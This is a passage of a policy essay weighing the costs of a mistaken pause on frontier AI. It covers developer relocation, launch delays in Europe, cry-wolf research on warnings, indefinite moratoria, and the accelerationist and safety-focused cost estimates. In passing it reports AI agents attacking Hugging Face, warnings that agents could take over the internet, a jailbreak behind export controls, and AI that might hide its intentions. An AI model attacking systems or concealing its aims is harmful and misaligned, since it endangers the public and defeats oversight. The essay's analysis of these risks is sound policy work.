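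The research itself moved, mostly within the country. States spent $250 million on it in 2007, and California came to produce 30 percent of American publications. Almost 30 percent of American papers had a foreign co-author. Americans worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

Far fewer stem-cell scientists moved than the talk at the time suggested. One prominent scientist, Roger Pedersen, left San Francisco for Britain in 2001. In a survey by Aaron Levine of Princeton, quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), American stem-cell scientists were significantly more likely than other biomedical scientists to have received job offers elsewhere. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive rules helped predict which countries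 these scientists preferred, although China appealed mainly to Americans of Chinese origin.

Publication records, which track actual moves rather than offers or preferences, show a brief rise in departures from the United States in 2003, but it was too small to be statistically significant and soon reversed. The shift toward California was clearer. Of the affected scientists who moved to another city, about 5 percent chose California in 2003 and 12 percent in 2006, after its voters had approved $3 billion for the field.

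A frontier pause would be stricter than the Bush policy, because private money would not get around it. Countries such as Germany and Italy, which restricted the research itself, may be a closer parallel. The restrictive countries produced only 11 percent of papers on human embryonic stem cells in these years, compared with 28 percent of other stem-cell papers. Public attitudes as well as law contributed to that gap, and it is weak evidence of whether scientists emigrated or changed subject. Still, it suggests the American recovery depended on the legal alternatives Bush had left open.

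### Threats to leave and what followed

AI companies have predicted several times that regulation would drive developers away. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act, but that "if we can't comply with them, we will cease operations", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. He had met European politicians in between, according to BusinessLIVE's *OpenAI to stay in Europe, says CEO* (2023). By December 2025, when the act's first duties for general-purpose models were in force, OpenAI and Anthropic were each looking for about 25,000 more square feet of office space in Dublin, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025).

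Altman's remark, made when he expected the draft to be softened, may have been a bargaining move. If it was, the fact that OpenAI stayed is weak evidence about what it would have done under harsher rules.

The next warnings concerned California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety protocols and answer to a new state board. OpenAI (2024) predicted in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The letter also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, made the same prediction as OpenAI in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. None of them estimated how many companies or people would leave.

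According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Wiener replied that leaving would be pointless because the bill covered any company doing business in the state. To escape it, a developer would also have had to give up its Californian customers. The governor vetoed the bill, so we don't know whether developers would have left.

In September 2025 California enacted a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. After it took effect in January 2026, the two most prominent developers expanded in San Francisco.

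OpenAI's offices in San Francisco passed a million square feet in March, according to The Real Deal's *Legal AI startup the latest to grow offices in San Francisco* (2026). Early in the year, Anthropic leased an entire 420,000-square-foot building, which it plans to use as its headquarters. By April it also had about a million square feet, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic signs another San Francisco office lease* (2026). By August, AI companies held a tenth of the city's office space, and the amount they held had grown by nearly 700 percent since 2022, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Companies Now Account For 10% Of San Francisco’s Office Space* (2026).

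SB 53, California's disclosure law, does not appear to have driven the leading developers out of the state. But Anthropic had supported it, and it doesn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model. A company might accept disclosure rules to stay near San Francisco's engineers, but still leave if staying meant stopping its main research.

### Late arrivals in Europe

Companies have held products back from Europe far more often than they have left it. These well-known AI products reached the EU later than the United States:

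| Product | United States | European Union | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | nearly 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Google's AI summaries in search | May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 months |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | 4 weeks |
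| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | under 3 months |

The median delay in Europe is five months, but this overstates the usual wait because people remember the products that arrived late. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4 and GPT-5 in Europe on the same day as in the United States.

Older laws, rather than the AI Act, caused several of these delays. Ireland's privacy regulator held up Bard and later asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' posts. Apple attributed its delay to the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Those rules covered the iPhone but not the Mac, and Apple offered the delayed features on European Macs in October 2024, which supports its explanation.

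However, the wording of a law doesn't fully explain where companies launch first. Britain kept almost the same privacy law after leaving the EU, yet Bard and the Claude website launched there at the same time as in the United States. The companies may have worried less about how British regulators would apply the rules, or they may have preferred to start with one English-speaking market.

Developers have kept some products out of the EU. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, its licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that could interpret images. European developers could use other models, but those who had built on Llama had to switch or do without the image features.

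### The Cato Institute on what regulation prevents

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the fullest argument that such losses are large. In a 2025 paper for the institute, Joshua Levine asks state and local lawmakers to count the opportunity costs of AI rules. In the short run, these are the cost of administering the rules and the output lost to them. In the long run, they are the products that are never made because a rule discouraged someone from trying.

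Levine worries most about rules that slow the spread of AI through the economy, such as requiring approval each time a company adapts a model to a new task. A factory that uses AI to save money could then lose the savings to paperwork. He also argues that heavy rules protect large companies from start-ups, because large companies can afford lawyers. He accepts that some regulation does no harm, and recommends trial schemes, like one in Utah, in which companies test products under relaxed rules.

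The app and investment studies support much of this. The drop in new entry lasted longer than any other effect, and the youngest companies lost a large share of their deals. These are losses in Levine's sense, because the missing apps did not appear in another country.

Levine's comparison between continents is weaker. The seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest European ones, and American start-ups received 165 percent more venture capital than European ones in 2023. Levine calls European regulation a key cause of these gaps, but Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were already far ahead of any European rival before the GDPR took effect, and Europe also has smaller capital markets and many languages. He adds that the AI Act is already discouraging launches, but most of the delays in the table had other legal causes.

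He says little about relocation, and one of his points is a reason to doubt it would happen. California's market is so large that companies tend to follow its rules in the products they sell everywhere. A bad Californian law therefore harms other states too, but a company also gains little by moving to Texas. His paper is useful evidence that broad rules would harm small developers and new uses of AI. A pause that applies to a handful of frontier companies and leaves existing models in use would do much less of that damage.

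### What keeps frontier developers in place

Moving abroad is harder for a frontier AI developer than for a biologist, who can join a foreign laboratory within months. The developer needs an enormous amount of computing, and most of the world's capacity is in the United States. Its investors, its largest customers and the engineers it hopes to hire are mostly there too. It can change its legal address quickly, but it would still be subject to any ban on training in American data centres if it kept using them.

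The risk that developers will move their computing abroad is harder to dismiss. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. A gigawatt can power several hundred thousand advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading chips each. Each allowance is about a third of what a 100,000-chip training run needs, so the US would have to approve larger sales before the Gulf could host the biggest runs.

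Those approvals also give Washington some control. To stop American companies from training models in Abu Dhabi, it could refuse to approve more chips or forbid the companies to train anywhere in the world. The June 2026 order against Anthropic already applied to foreign nationals in every country. Installed chips are harder to control. Officials can threaten to withhold replacements but can't easily take the chips back, so each large export approval makes a later pause a little easier to escape.

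Researchers are probably the most mobile part of a frontier company. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in several countries, so a company could shift some work abroad without anyone changing employer. Many researchers in the United States were born elsewhere and could go home. Researchers who moved would still need chips, so such moves would matter more if the Gulf or another region had spare computing capacity.

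Whether developers leave depends as much on how long they expect a pause to last as on how strict it is. A company that needs nine months to set up large training runs abroad has no reason to start for a six-month pause. It might start at once if it expected the pause to stretch to three years, as the planned twelve-month pause on gain-of-function research did. A government that acts on a false alarm can limit departures by setting an end date that companies believe.

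### Which moves would reverse

Product launches are the easiest loss to reverse. ChatGPT returned to Italy after OpenAI changed its privacy notices, and every product in the table eventually reached Europe. A company that launches late may still lose customers to a competitor.

Research collaborations can also return to normal quickly, because nobody has to move. Little is known about how many scientists who have settled abroad return when a rule changes, but a new job, a spouse's career and children in school all make returning less likely.

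Data centres built abroad would stay there after a mistaken pause ended, but a developer could resume training in the United States and use the foreign site to serve customers. The country would then lose some investment but not necessarily its research. A headquarters would be the hardest to bring back if staff and executives had moved with it, though this is a guess, because no leading AI developer has made such a move in response to safety rules. Start-ups that never found funding are permanently lost, but other founders may later try the same ideas.

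The GDPR is still in force, so it provides no evidence of what happens after a government admits a mistake. The stem-cell limits ended, but American research had already recovered by then. Conclusions about reversal therefore rest mostly on how hard each move is to undo.

### A national pause and an international one

A national pause gives companies a reason to leave and other governments a reason to invite them. In interviews that Vakili and colleagues cite, people in China, India and Brazil described American reluctance over embryonic stem cells as an opening for their own countries. A government that thought an American AI warning was mistaken could see the same opening and offer visas, cheap power and light rules. If the warning was false, that government would keep whatever had moved there.

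An international pause removes the incentive to relocate if it covers every country with enough chips and electricity for frontier training. An agreement between only the United States and China would not remove it, because Europe, Japan and the Gulf would be left out. The two governments could close most of that gap by refusing to supply chips for frontier training in those places. Developers who wanted to continue would then have to work in secret, and a hidden project large enough to matter is much harder to run than one that has relocated openly.

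A worldwide pause would also make a false alarm more harmful, because no country would continue the paused work. When the United States restricted stem-cell funding, work continued in Britain, Israel and Singapore, and American scientists could join it and learn from its results. Under a worldwide pause, there would be no foreign results to show that the warning had been wrong, and no foreign work to copy when the pause ended.

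## Does a false alarm use up political support?

A government that restricts AI because of a false alarm may need political support again when a real danger appears. Some people fear that the mistake would discredit later warnings and leave officials unable to act on a true one. Others fear that the restriction would never end, because officials would find it easier to extend it than to admit their error.

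If the first group is right, *C*, the cost of acting on a false alarm, should include a higher chance of missing a real danger later. If the second group is right, the losses from a one-year delay are a poor estimate of *C*, because the delay could last much longer.

### Experiments, tornadoes and the cry-wolf effect

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told people in laboratory experiments they were about to receive a painful shock, then cancelled it. Each false alarm made them trust the warning system less, according to the science magazine Nautilus. His 1984 book on these experiments, *Cry Wolf*, became the starting point for later research.

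Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside the laboratory, because about three in four American warnings are false alarms and the proportion varies by area. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with more and fewer false alarms, holding other factors constant. A one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm ratio (roughly the typical difference between areas) increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

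Simmons and Sutter measured deaths, not whether people took shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a real warning about what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Yet they did not perceive a higher rate of false alarms than people elsewhere did, so it is unclear how the false alarms could have changed their behavior. Perhaps people learn from experience without keeping count, or perhaps these counties differ in some way the researchers did not measure.

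A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to their counties' false-alarm records. The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act. But the average ratio in these counties was about 87 percent, and almost a third of the respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect because so few respondents lived in places with accurate warnings.

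Apparent complacency can also have other causes. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes in Georgia. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had no safe place to go. Sixteen people died in the tornadoes, 11 of them in manufactured-home parks without storm shelters.

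Missed warnings damage trust too. In an online experiment that Nautilus describes, people received ten seasonal forecasts and could pay for protection against extreme weather. Those whose forecasts often gave false alarms bought less protection than those with accurate forecasts. People bought more if their forecasts often missed bad seasons, whatever the forecast said, because they no longer trusted forecasts of a safe season. If a government fails to act on a true AI warning, the public might similarly demand restrictions for years afterwards, including unnecessary ones.

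### When there is only one alarm

The tornado studies measure what happens after many false alarms, each of which takes up perhaps half an hour of a household's time. A national pause would be a single decision costing billions of dollars. Nobody could calculate a false-alarm ratio from one pause, and people might never agree that the alarm was false.

Research on single false alarms finds that they divide people. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a statewide alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to correct it. Afterwards one resident said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time. Major and Atwood, in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, also found that after a publicized earthquake prediction failed, some people considered the news reports less believable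 than before and others more believable.

Volcanic evacuations are closer to an AI pause, because officials have to cause large and visible disruption on uncertain evidence. In 1976, authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated more than 70,000 people from around the volcano La Soufrière for several months, but the major eruption they feared never came. French scientists quarrelled bitterly over the decision. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* reports that later assessments nevertheless considered it justified, while failures to warn before deadly eruptions in Colombia, Japan and New Zealand brought lasting criticism. The paper adds that officials keep more credibility if they present an alert as a sign of raised risk instead of a firm prediction.

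A false alarm may do more damage to the officials who raise it than to public trust. The director of the US Centers for Disease Control lost his job within months of the 1976 swine flu campaign. The World Health Organization faced an international inquiry after the flu pandemic it declared in 2009 proved milder than expected. It did not declare Ebola in West Africa an international emergency until August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. Some public health experts think the earlier criticism had made it hesitant, though it also worried about harming the economies of the affected countries.

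A false alarm should lower trust less when that trust rests on more evidence. Suppose officials give a type of warning a 30 percent chance of being true. If that figure rests on the equivalent of ten past warnings, three of them true, one more false alarm lowers it to 3 in 11, or 27 percent. If it rests on the equivalent of only two past warnings, the same false alarm lowers it to 20 percent. Officials who need a probability of at least 5 percent to act would still act on the next warning in both cases, but those who need at least 25 percent would act only in the first.

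AI warnings have a short record, so trust in them is more like the second case. Companies that lost money in a mistaken pause would also have a strong reason to remind legislators of it, while tornado sirens face no such lobbying.

### Why AI rules retreated between 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company paused and no government required one to.

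The letter did not predict a disaster within six months, so the absence of one did not prove it wrong. Governments also remained attentive to AI. That autumn, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier models.

Safety advocates suffered their next major setback in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 after heavy lobbying by technology companies, investors and several members of Congress. Many opponents called the dangers speculative, but Newsom wrote that the state must not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security.

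Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and a year later he signed the narrower SB 53, which left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely. Lobbying explains this retreat much better than a failed warning does. Legislators doubted a danger they had not yet seen, which is different from losing trust after an earlier restriction proved unnecessary.

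A change of government mostly explains the repeal of Biden's AI order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Republicans had promised the repeal in their party platform six months earlier, saying the order hindered innovation and promoted left-wing ideas.

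The administration did use failed predictions to argue against regulation. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", arguing that no company's model had improved itself rapidly and left the others behind. This is the clearest example of an official using an unfulfilled alarm against safety advocates, but it came seven months after the repeal. In June 2026 the administration intervened anyway, imposing export controls on Anthropic's models because it feared cyberattacks.

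In Europe, industry and foreign pressure both contributed to the proposal to delay parts of the EU AI Act. In July 2025, more than 40 heads of European companies asked for a two-year delay to the Act. That November, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser report that observers believed the Trump administration had influenced the decision.

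The timetable did not change for the duties on general-purpose models, which include managing catastrophic risks from the most capable ones. If a loss of faith in warnings about frontier AI had caused the retreat, those duties would have been the obvious ones to delay.

No government had restricted frontier development before these retreats, so none of them followed a restriction that proved unnecessary. They are evidence that safety rules can lose support before anyone has acted on a false alarm, but we can infer little from them about how much more support a mistaken pause would lose.

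### Public opinion and new bills after June 2026

The export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which the government withdrew after 18 days, are the closest thing to a test of this. Public concern and congressional interest do not seem to have fallen after June, though they should have if false alarms quickly used up political support.

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compared five surveys with different wording, and all of them found more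 negative than positive views of AI.

These polls measure how worried people were after June, but not how much their views had changed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that concern had risen sharply by September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about human extinction from AI rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 percent.

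In 2023 the two groups were about equally worried, so a restriction could have drawn support from both. Because the gap between them has grown since then, a mistaken pause under a Democratic president might now lose conservative support quickly, even if national concern stayed high.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

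Members of Congress kept proposing new rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals on the table by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a model it considered dangerous. They differ in what else they would do:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to follow
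- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model
- the SAFE AI Act, a draft that would station government evaluators inside AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence. None of these bills has become law, and only one Republican backs the SAFE AI Act. Sponsors give up little by introducing a bill, so the number of bills is better evidence of attention than of the votes needed to pass one.

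The June mistake therefore did not end political interest in AI safety, but it may have reduced it. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, and the company leaders' warnings in September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on a poll that came just after such warnings. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) add in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres had become an issue in major election campaigns. Any of these could have raised concern more than the June controls lowered it.

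The June case was also mild, and many people may not regard the alarm as false, since much of the evidence against it comes from Anthropic. The June warning came from officials worried about a jailbreak, while the September warnings came from the companies' own leaders, so people who stopped trusting the Commerce Department had no particular reason to stop trusting Amodei. Surveying the same people in May and August, and asking whether they had heard of the controls, could have separated some of these effects.

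### Could a temporary pause become indefinite?

Some fear the opposite, that a pause would be too popular or too hard to undo. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date, delaying its spread by more than ten years. He thought governments could do this by passing an open-ended ban, repeatedly extending a temporary one, or making the rules so strict that they amounted to a ban.

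He gives three reasons why extending a pause might become the default. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions, so a pause that ends only with proof might last for decades. Chips and better methods would accumulate during the pause, so officials might hesitate to lift it for fear of a sudden jump in capabilities. People with other motives, such as protecting jobs, might join the campaign to keep it.

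These reasons apply especially strongly to a false alarm. If the danger never existed, safety research could not find and fix it, and officials could treat the lack of a solution as a reason to continue the intervention.

Barnett divides past moratoriums into those that governments soon lifted, such as the one on recombinant DNA, and those that turned into lasting bans. His best example of a lasting ban is Germany, where a three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. But an earlier German government had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, after decades of campaigning against nuclear power, so the moratorium revived an old policy. His example of nuclear testing is weaker, because the 1958 moratorium ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests.

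He also argues that a very long pause would need worldwide surveillance, and perhaps a world government, because computing keeps getting cheaper and any country that broke the pause could become immensely rich. Those requirements would make an indefinite pause more harmful but also less likely. A commenter on his essay replied that countries would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule to maintain it. Another argued that governments need a way to stop AI development even if they never use it, because they could not build one in time once the danger was clear. Barnett objects to an indefinite pause, but is uncertain whether a brief one would do more good than harm.

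### End dates and renewal votes

An obvious reply is to write an end date into the law. Supporters of a pause would then need a majority to keep it past that date, instead of opponents needing one to repeal it.

Suppose a pause lasts six months at a time and Congress has to vote for each extension. A ten-year pause would have to survive 19 votes. If each vote had an 80 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance of a ten-year pause would be about 1 percent. At 90 percent, the chance would be about 14 percent. So renewal votes provide strong protection against a prolonged pause when their outcome is in doubt, but much less when they become routine.

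Some temporary measures in the United States have expired on schedule, and others have been renewed. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. In 1998 Congress passed a three-year moratorium on taxing internet access, then extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. An AI pause that the president could extend with a signature would probably last longer than one that needed a vote in both houses of Congress.

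A required renewal works better if the law also requires officials to justify it, for example by publishing the results of new tests, the losses so far and the evidence that would persuade them to stop. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recommend building this kind of learning into AI regulation from the start, because institutions tend to prefer stability and leave rules in place even when new evidence suggests they should change.

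If the warning is true, however, an end date could let a pause expire because Congress is deadlocked, even if no one thinks the danger has passed. A law could reduce that risk by replacing an expired pause with a milder measure, such as a limit on research computing.

### The practice-run argument and Covid

Supporters of early action argue that even an unnecessary pause could make a later one easier. The AI Futures Project has made this case for pacing. A government that had paused AI once would know which companies to contact, which data centres to inspect and which legal powers held up in court. Many people also think nobody can stop technological progress, and seeing a government do it might change their minds.

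South Korea is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, killed 38 people there. The government then changed its laws to speed up the approval of new tests, which helped it test for Covid quickly in 2020. But MERS was a real danger, and the response had visibly fallen short, so South Koreans had good reason to want a stronger one next time.

Officials in Washington also got some practice from the June 2026 controls, but they did not learn how to verify that a company had stopped training, which is the harder part of a development pause.

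Covid itself is the main objection. Governments learned a great deal about closing schools, tracing infections and producing vaccines, but many people came to resent the measures, and the United States lost some of the authority and political support it needed to use what it had learned. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 US states that had passed laws permanently weakening public health powers by September 2021. In August 2025 the federal health department began cancelling about $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects, although mRNA was the technology behind the most successful American Covid vaccines.

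Covid was a real danger that killed more than a million Americans, yet support for restrictions still eroded. Support for an AI restriction might erode even further if the danger turned out not to exist. However, lockdowns disrupted almost everyone's daily life, while most people would hardly notice a pause in frontier AI development. The losses would fall mainly on AI companies, their investors and their suppliers. They are few but well funded, so the backlash would more likely come through lobbying and election spending than through public anger.

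Officials can get some of the practice without a pause. They could rehearse data centre inspections, test ways to measure how companies use their chips, and run exercises in which companies agree to stop a training run for a day. If the danger never appeared, these preparations would have cost little, and opponents would have no failed pause to cite.

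## Why accelerationists and safety-focused analysts reach different totals

Plausible estimates of most of these costs differ by a factor of ten or more, so people can accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether a government should risk a false alarm. Accelerationists think faster AI development is better on balance and want strong proof before anyone restricts it. Safety-focused analysts weigh catastrophic risk heavily and accept some delay to reduce it.

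### The case for speed

Matthew Barnett, who warned in 2023 that an AI pause could become indefinite, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, he argues that stopping electricity, though it was only one technology, would have held back most others. He cites simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labour raises economic growth tenfold or more. If so, AI would drive nearly all improvements in living standards, and supporters of a pause could no longer claim to favour growth in everything except AI.

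The comparison with electricity works better against a long ban than against a one-year pause. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. A year without better generators would have slowed that slightly, and the existing generators would have kept running. Barnett could reply that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did, so each lost year matters more.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) bases his position on what AI could do for the billions of people alive today, through faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. He also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces for AI (Zvi Mowshowitz, *You Better Mechanize*).

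President Trump's argument is mostly about rivalry. Two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In June he had said that the United States was beating China "by a lot" and that "the good far outweighs the bad" (Quartz, 2026).

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to suit one's own company. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) summed up his approach as unwinding federal safety work and letting the companies "cook". It added that both sides had money at stake, since Sacks came from Silicon Valley and Anthropic was raising billions to build the technology it feared.

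### The case for delay

Safety-focused analysts disagree about how much delay they want. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments slow AI research enough to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. Its researchers believe people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gives the plan a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening and thinks it would still leave about a 15 percent chance of catastrophe (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

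His colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, so he expects the slowdown to last many years.

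Amodei is more optimistic. He expects AI to cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and thinks the right choices can make its risks very small, though in September he warned that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Instead of a pause, he proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

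Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a much longer halt, under an international treaty with no end date. Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

### Ball and Rao

Dean Ball fits neither camp. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and is sceptical of most proposals for governing AI. Yet he told the organisation in an interview that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years. He also regards AI-assisted research on biological weapons as a real threat and worries about the power AI companies could gain.

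Ball thinks a democratic government is meant to be reactive, with officials responding after the public demands action. This approach should produce few false alarms. But if AI research accelerates as quickly as Amodei fears, a government that waits for public demand may act too late. Waiting doesn't guarantee a careful response either, as the improvised controls of June 2026 showed.

Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports a slowdown on accelerationist grounds, arguing that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If he is right, mild pacing could do very little harm even on a false alarm.

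### Five inputs behind the disagreement

The camps differ most openly over the probability that a warning is true, which is mainly a disagreement about forecasts. Both can accept that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but they disagree about what stronger agents would do. Amodei objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how companies build their models and how governments oversee them. In his view, a probability is meaningful only if the person giving it also says what precautions they expect.

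Accelerationists and safety-focused analysts disagree surprisingly little about how much growth AI would add. Barnett expects the growth rate to rise at least tenfold. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70 percent a year, even with strict limits on AI. Mainstream economists forecast much lower growth than either.

The camps value growth differently. One reader who replied to Barnett wrote that growth above 10 percent a year now looks almost inevitable, so he gives it lower priority than he used to. That is sensible if extra income matters less to people who are already rich, but the argument is weaker for a family in extreme poverty or a patient who needs a treatment soon.

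Analysts must also forecast how much of the lost benefit people would later recover, and nobody has tested such a forecast on AI. The possibility of a sudden jump in capabilities after a pause creates a difficulty for both sides. Opponents of pausing who warn of this jump are also predicting that AI would make up much of the lost time. Safety-focused analysts who fear it can't count on rapid recovery to limit the losses from a false alarm while also proposing rules to prevent the jump.

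The camps disagree partly about how far the United States is ahead of China. Trump says it is far ahead, while Lifland thinks its lead is nowhere near long enough for the slowdown he wants. A long lead is a reason to feel safer about pausing, but Trump still opposes a slowdown because he expects the winner to gain so much that he considers any risk to the lead unacceptable. Lifland wants to deal with the short lead through an agreement with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that China might accept one because it is behind and an enforced tie would help it catch up.

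The last input is whether officials would lift the measure on time. Barnett predicts that many forces would keep a pause going, whereas supporters of renewal votes expect Congress to end one that no longer serves its purpose. The camps also disagree about what "on time" means. An accelerationist would end a pause when the evidence for danger looked weak, while Lifland would prevent dangerous AI until researchers knew with high confidence how to build it safely. If a pause lasted ten years because nobody could prove safety, Lifland would therefore consider it a success, and an accelerationist would consider it a failure.

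### The same pause calculated twice

The example of a US pause planned for one year while China continues shows how much these differences matter. In this example, a warning is true if development at full speed would kill everyone. Jones values a life at $10 million, which makes the lives of 340 million Americans worth $3,400 trillion.

The break-even rule also needs an estimate of what the pause would achieve. Gan assumed that a year's pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. That removes 47 percent of the danger, so acting on a true warning saves about $1,590 trillion before costs. If the pause costs *C* whether or not the warning is true, acting is worthwhile when

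*p* > *C* / $1,590 trillion

Both calculations use this saving, although many accelerationists would consider it far too high. The other inputs are:

| Input | Accelerationist | Safety-focused | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the warning is true | 5 percent | 75 percent | low end of the median answers in researcher surveys; the AI Futures Project's risk at full speed |
| Growth AI would add | 18 points a year | 18 points a year | the case of 20 percent growth, since both camps expect a dramatic rise |
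| Recovery of lost output | none for 25 years | complete within five years | Clancy's 25-year horizon; the earlier example of an even catch-up |
| Time without the AI lead | 25 years | one year | an assumed permanent loss; China 11 months ahead if its research runs at about half the American speed |
| Length of the pause | 38 months | 12 months | the pause on gain-of-function research; the planned date |

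Nobody has published an estimate of what losing the AI lead to China would cost the US, so we assume a cost of 5 percent of US output, or $1.5 trillion a year, for as long as China stays ahead.

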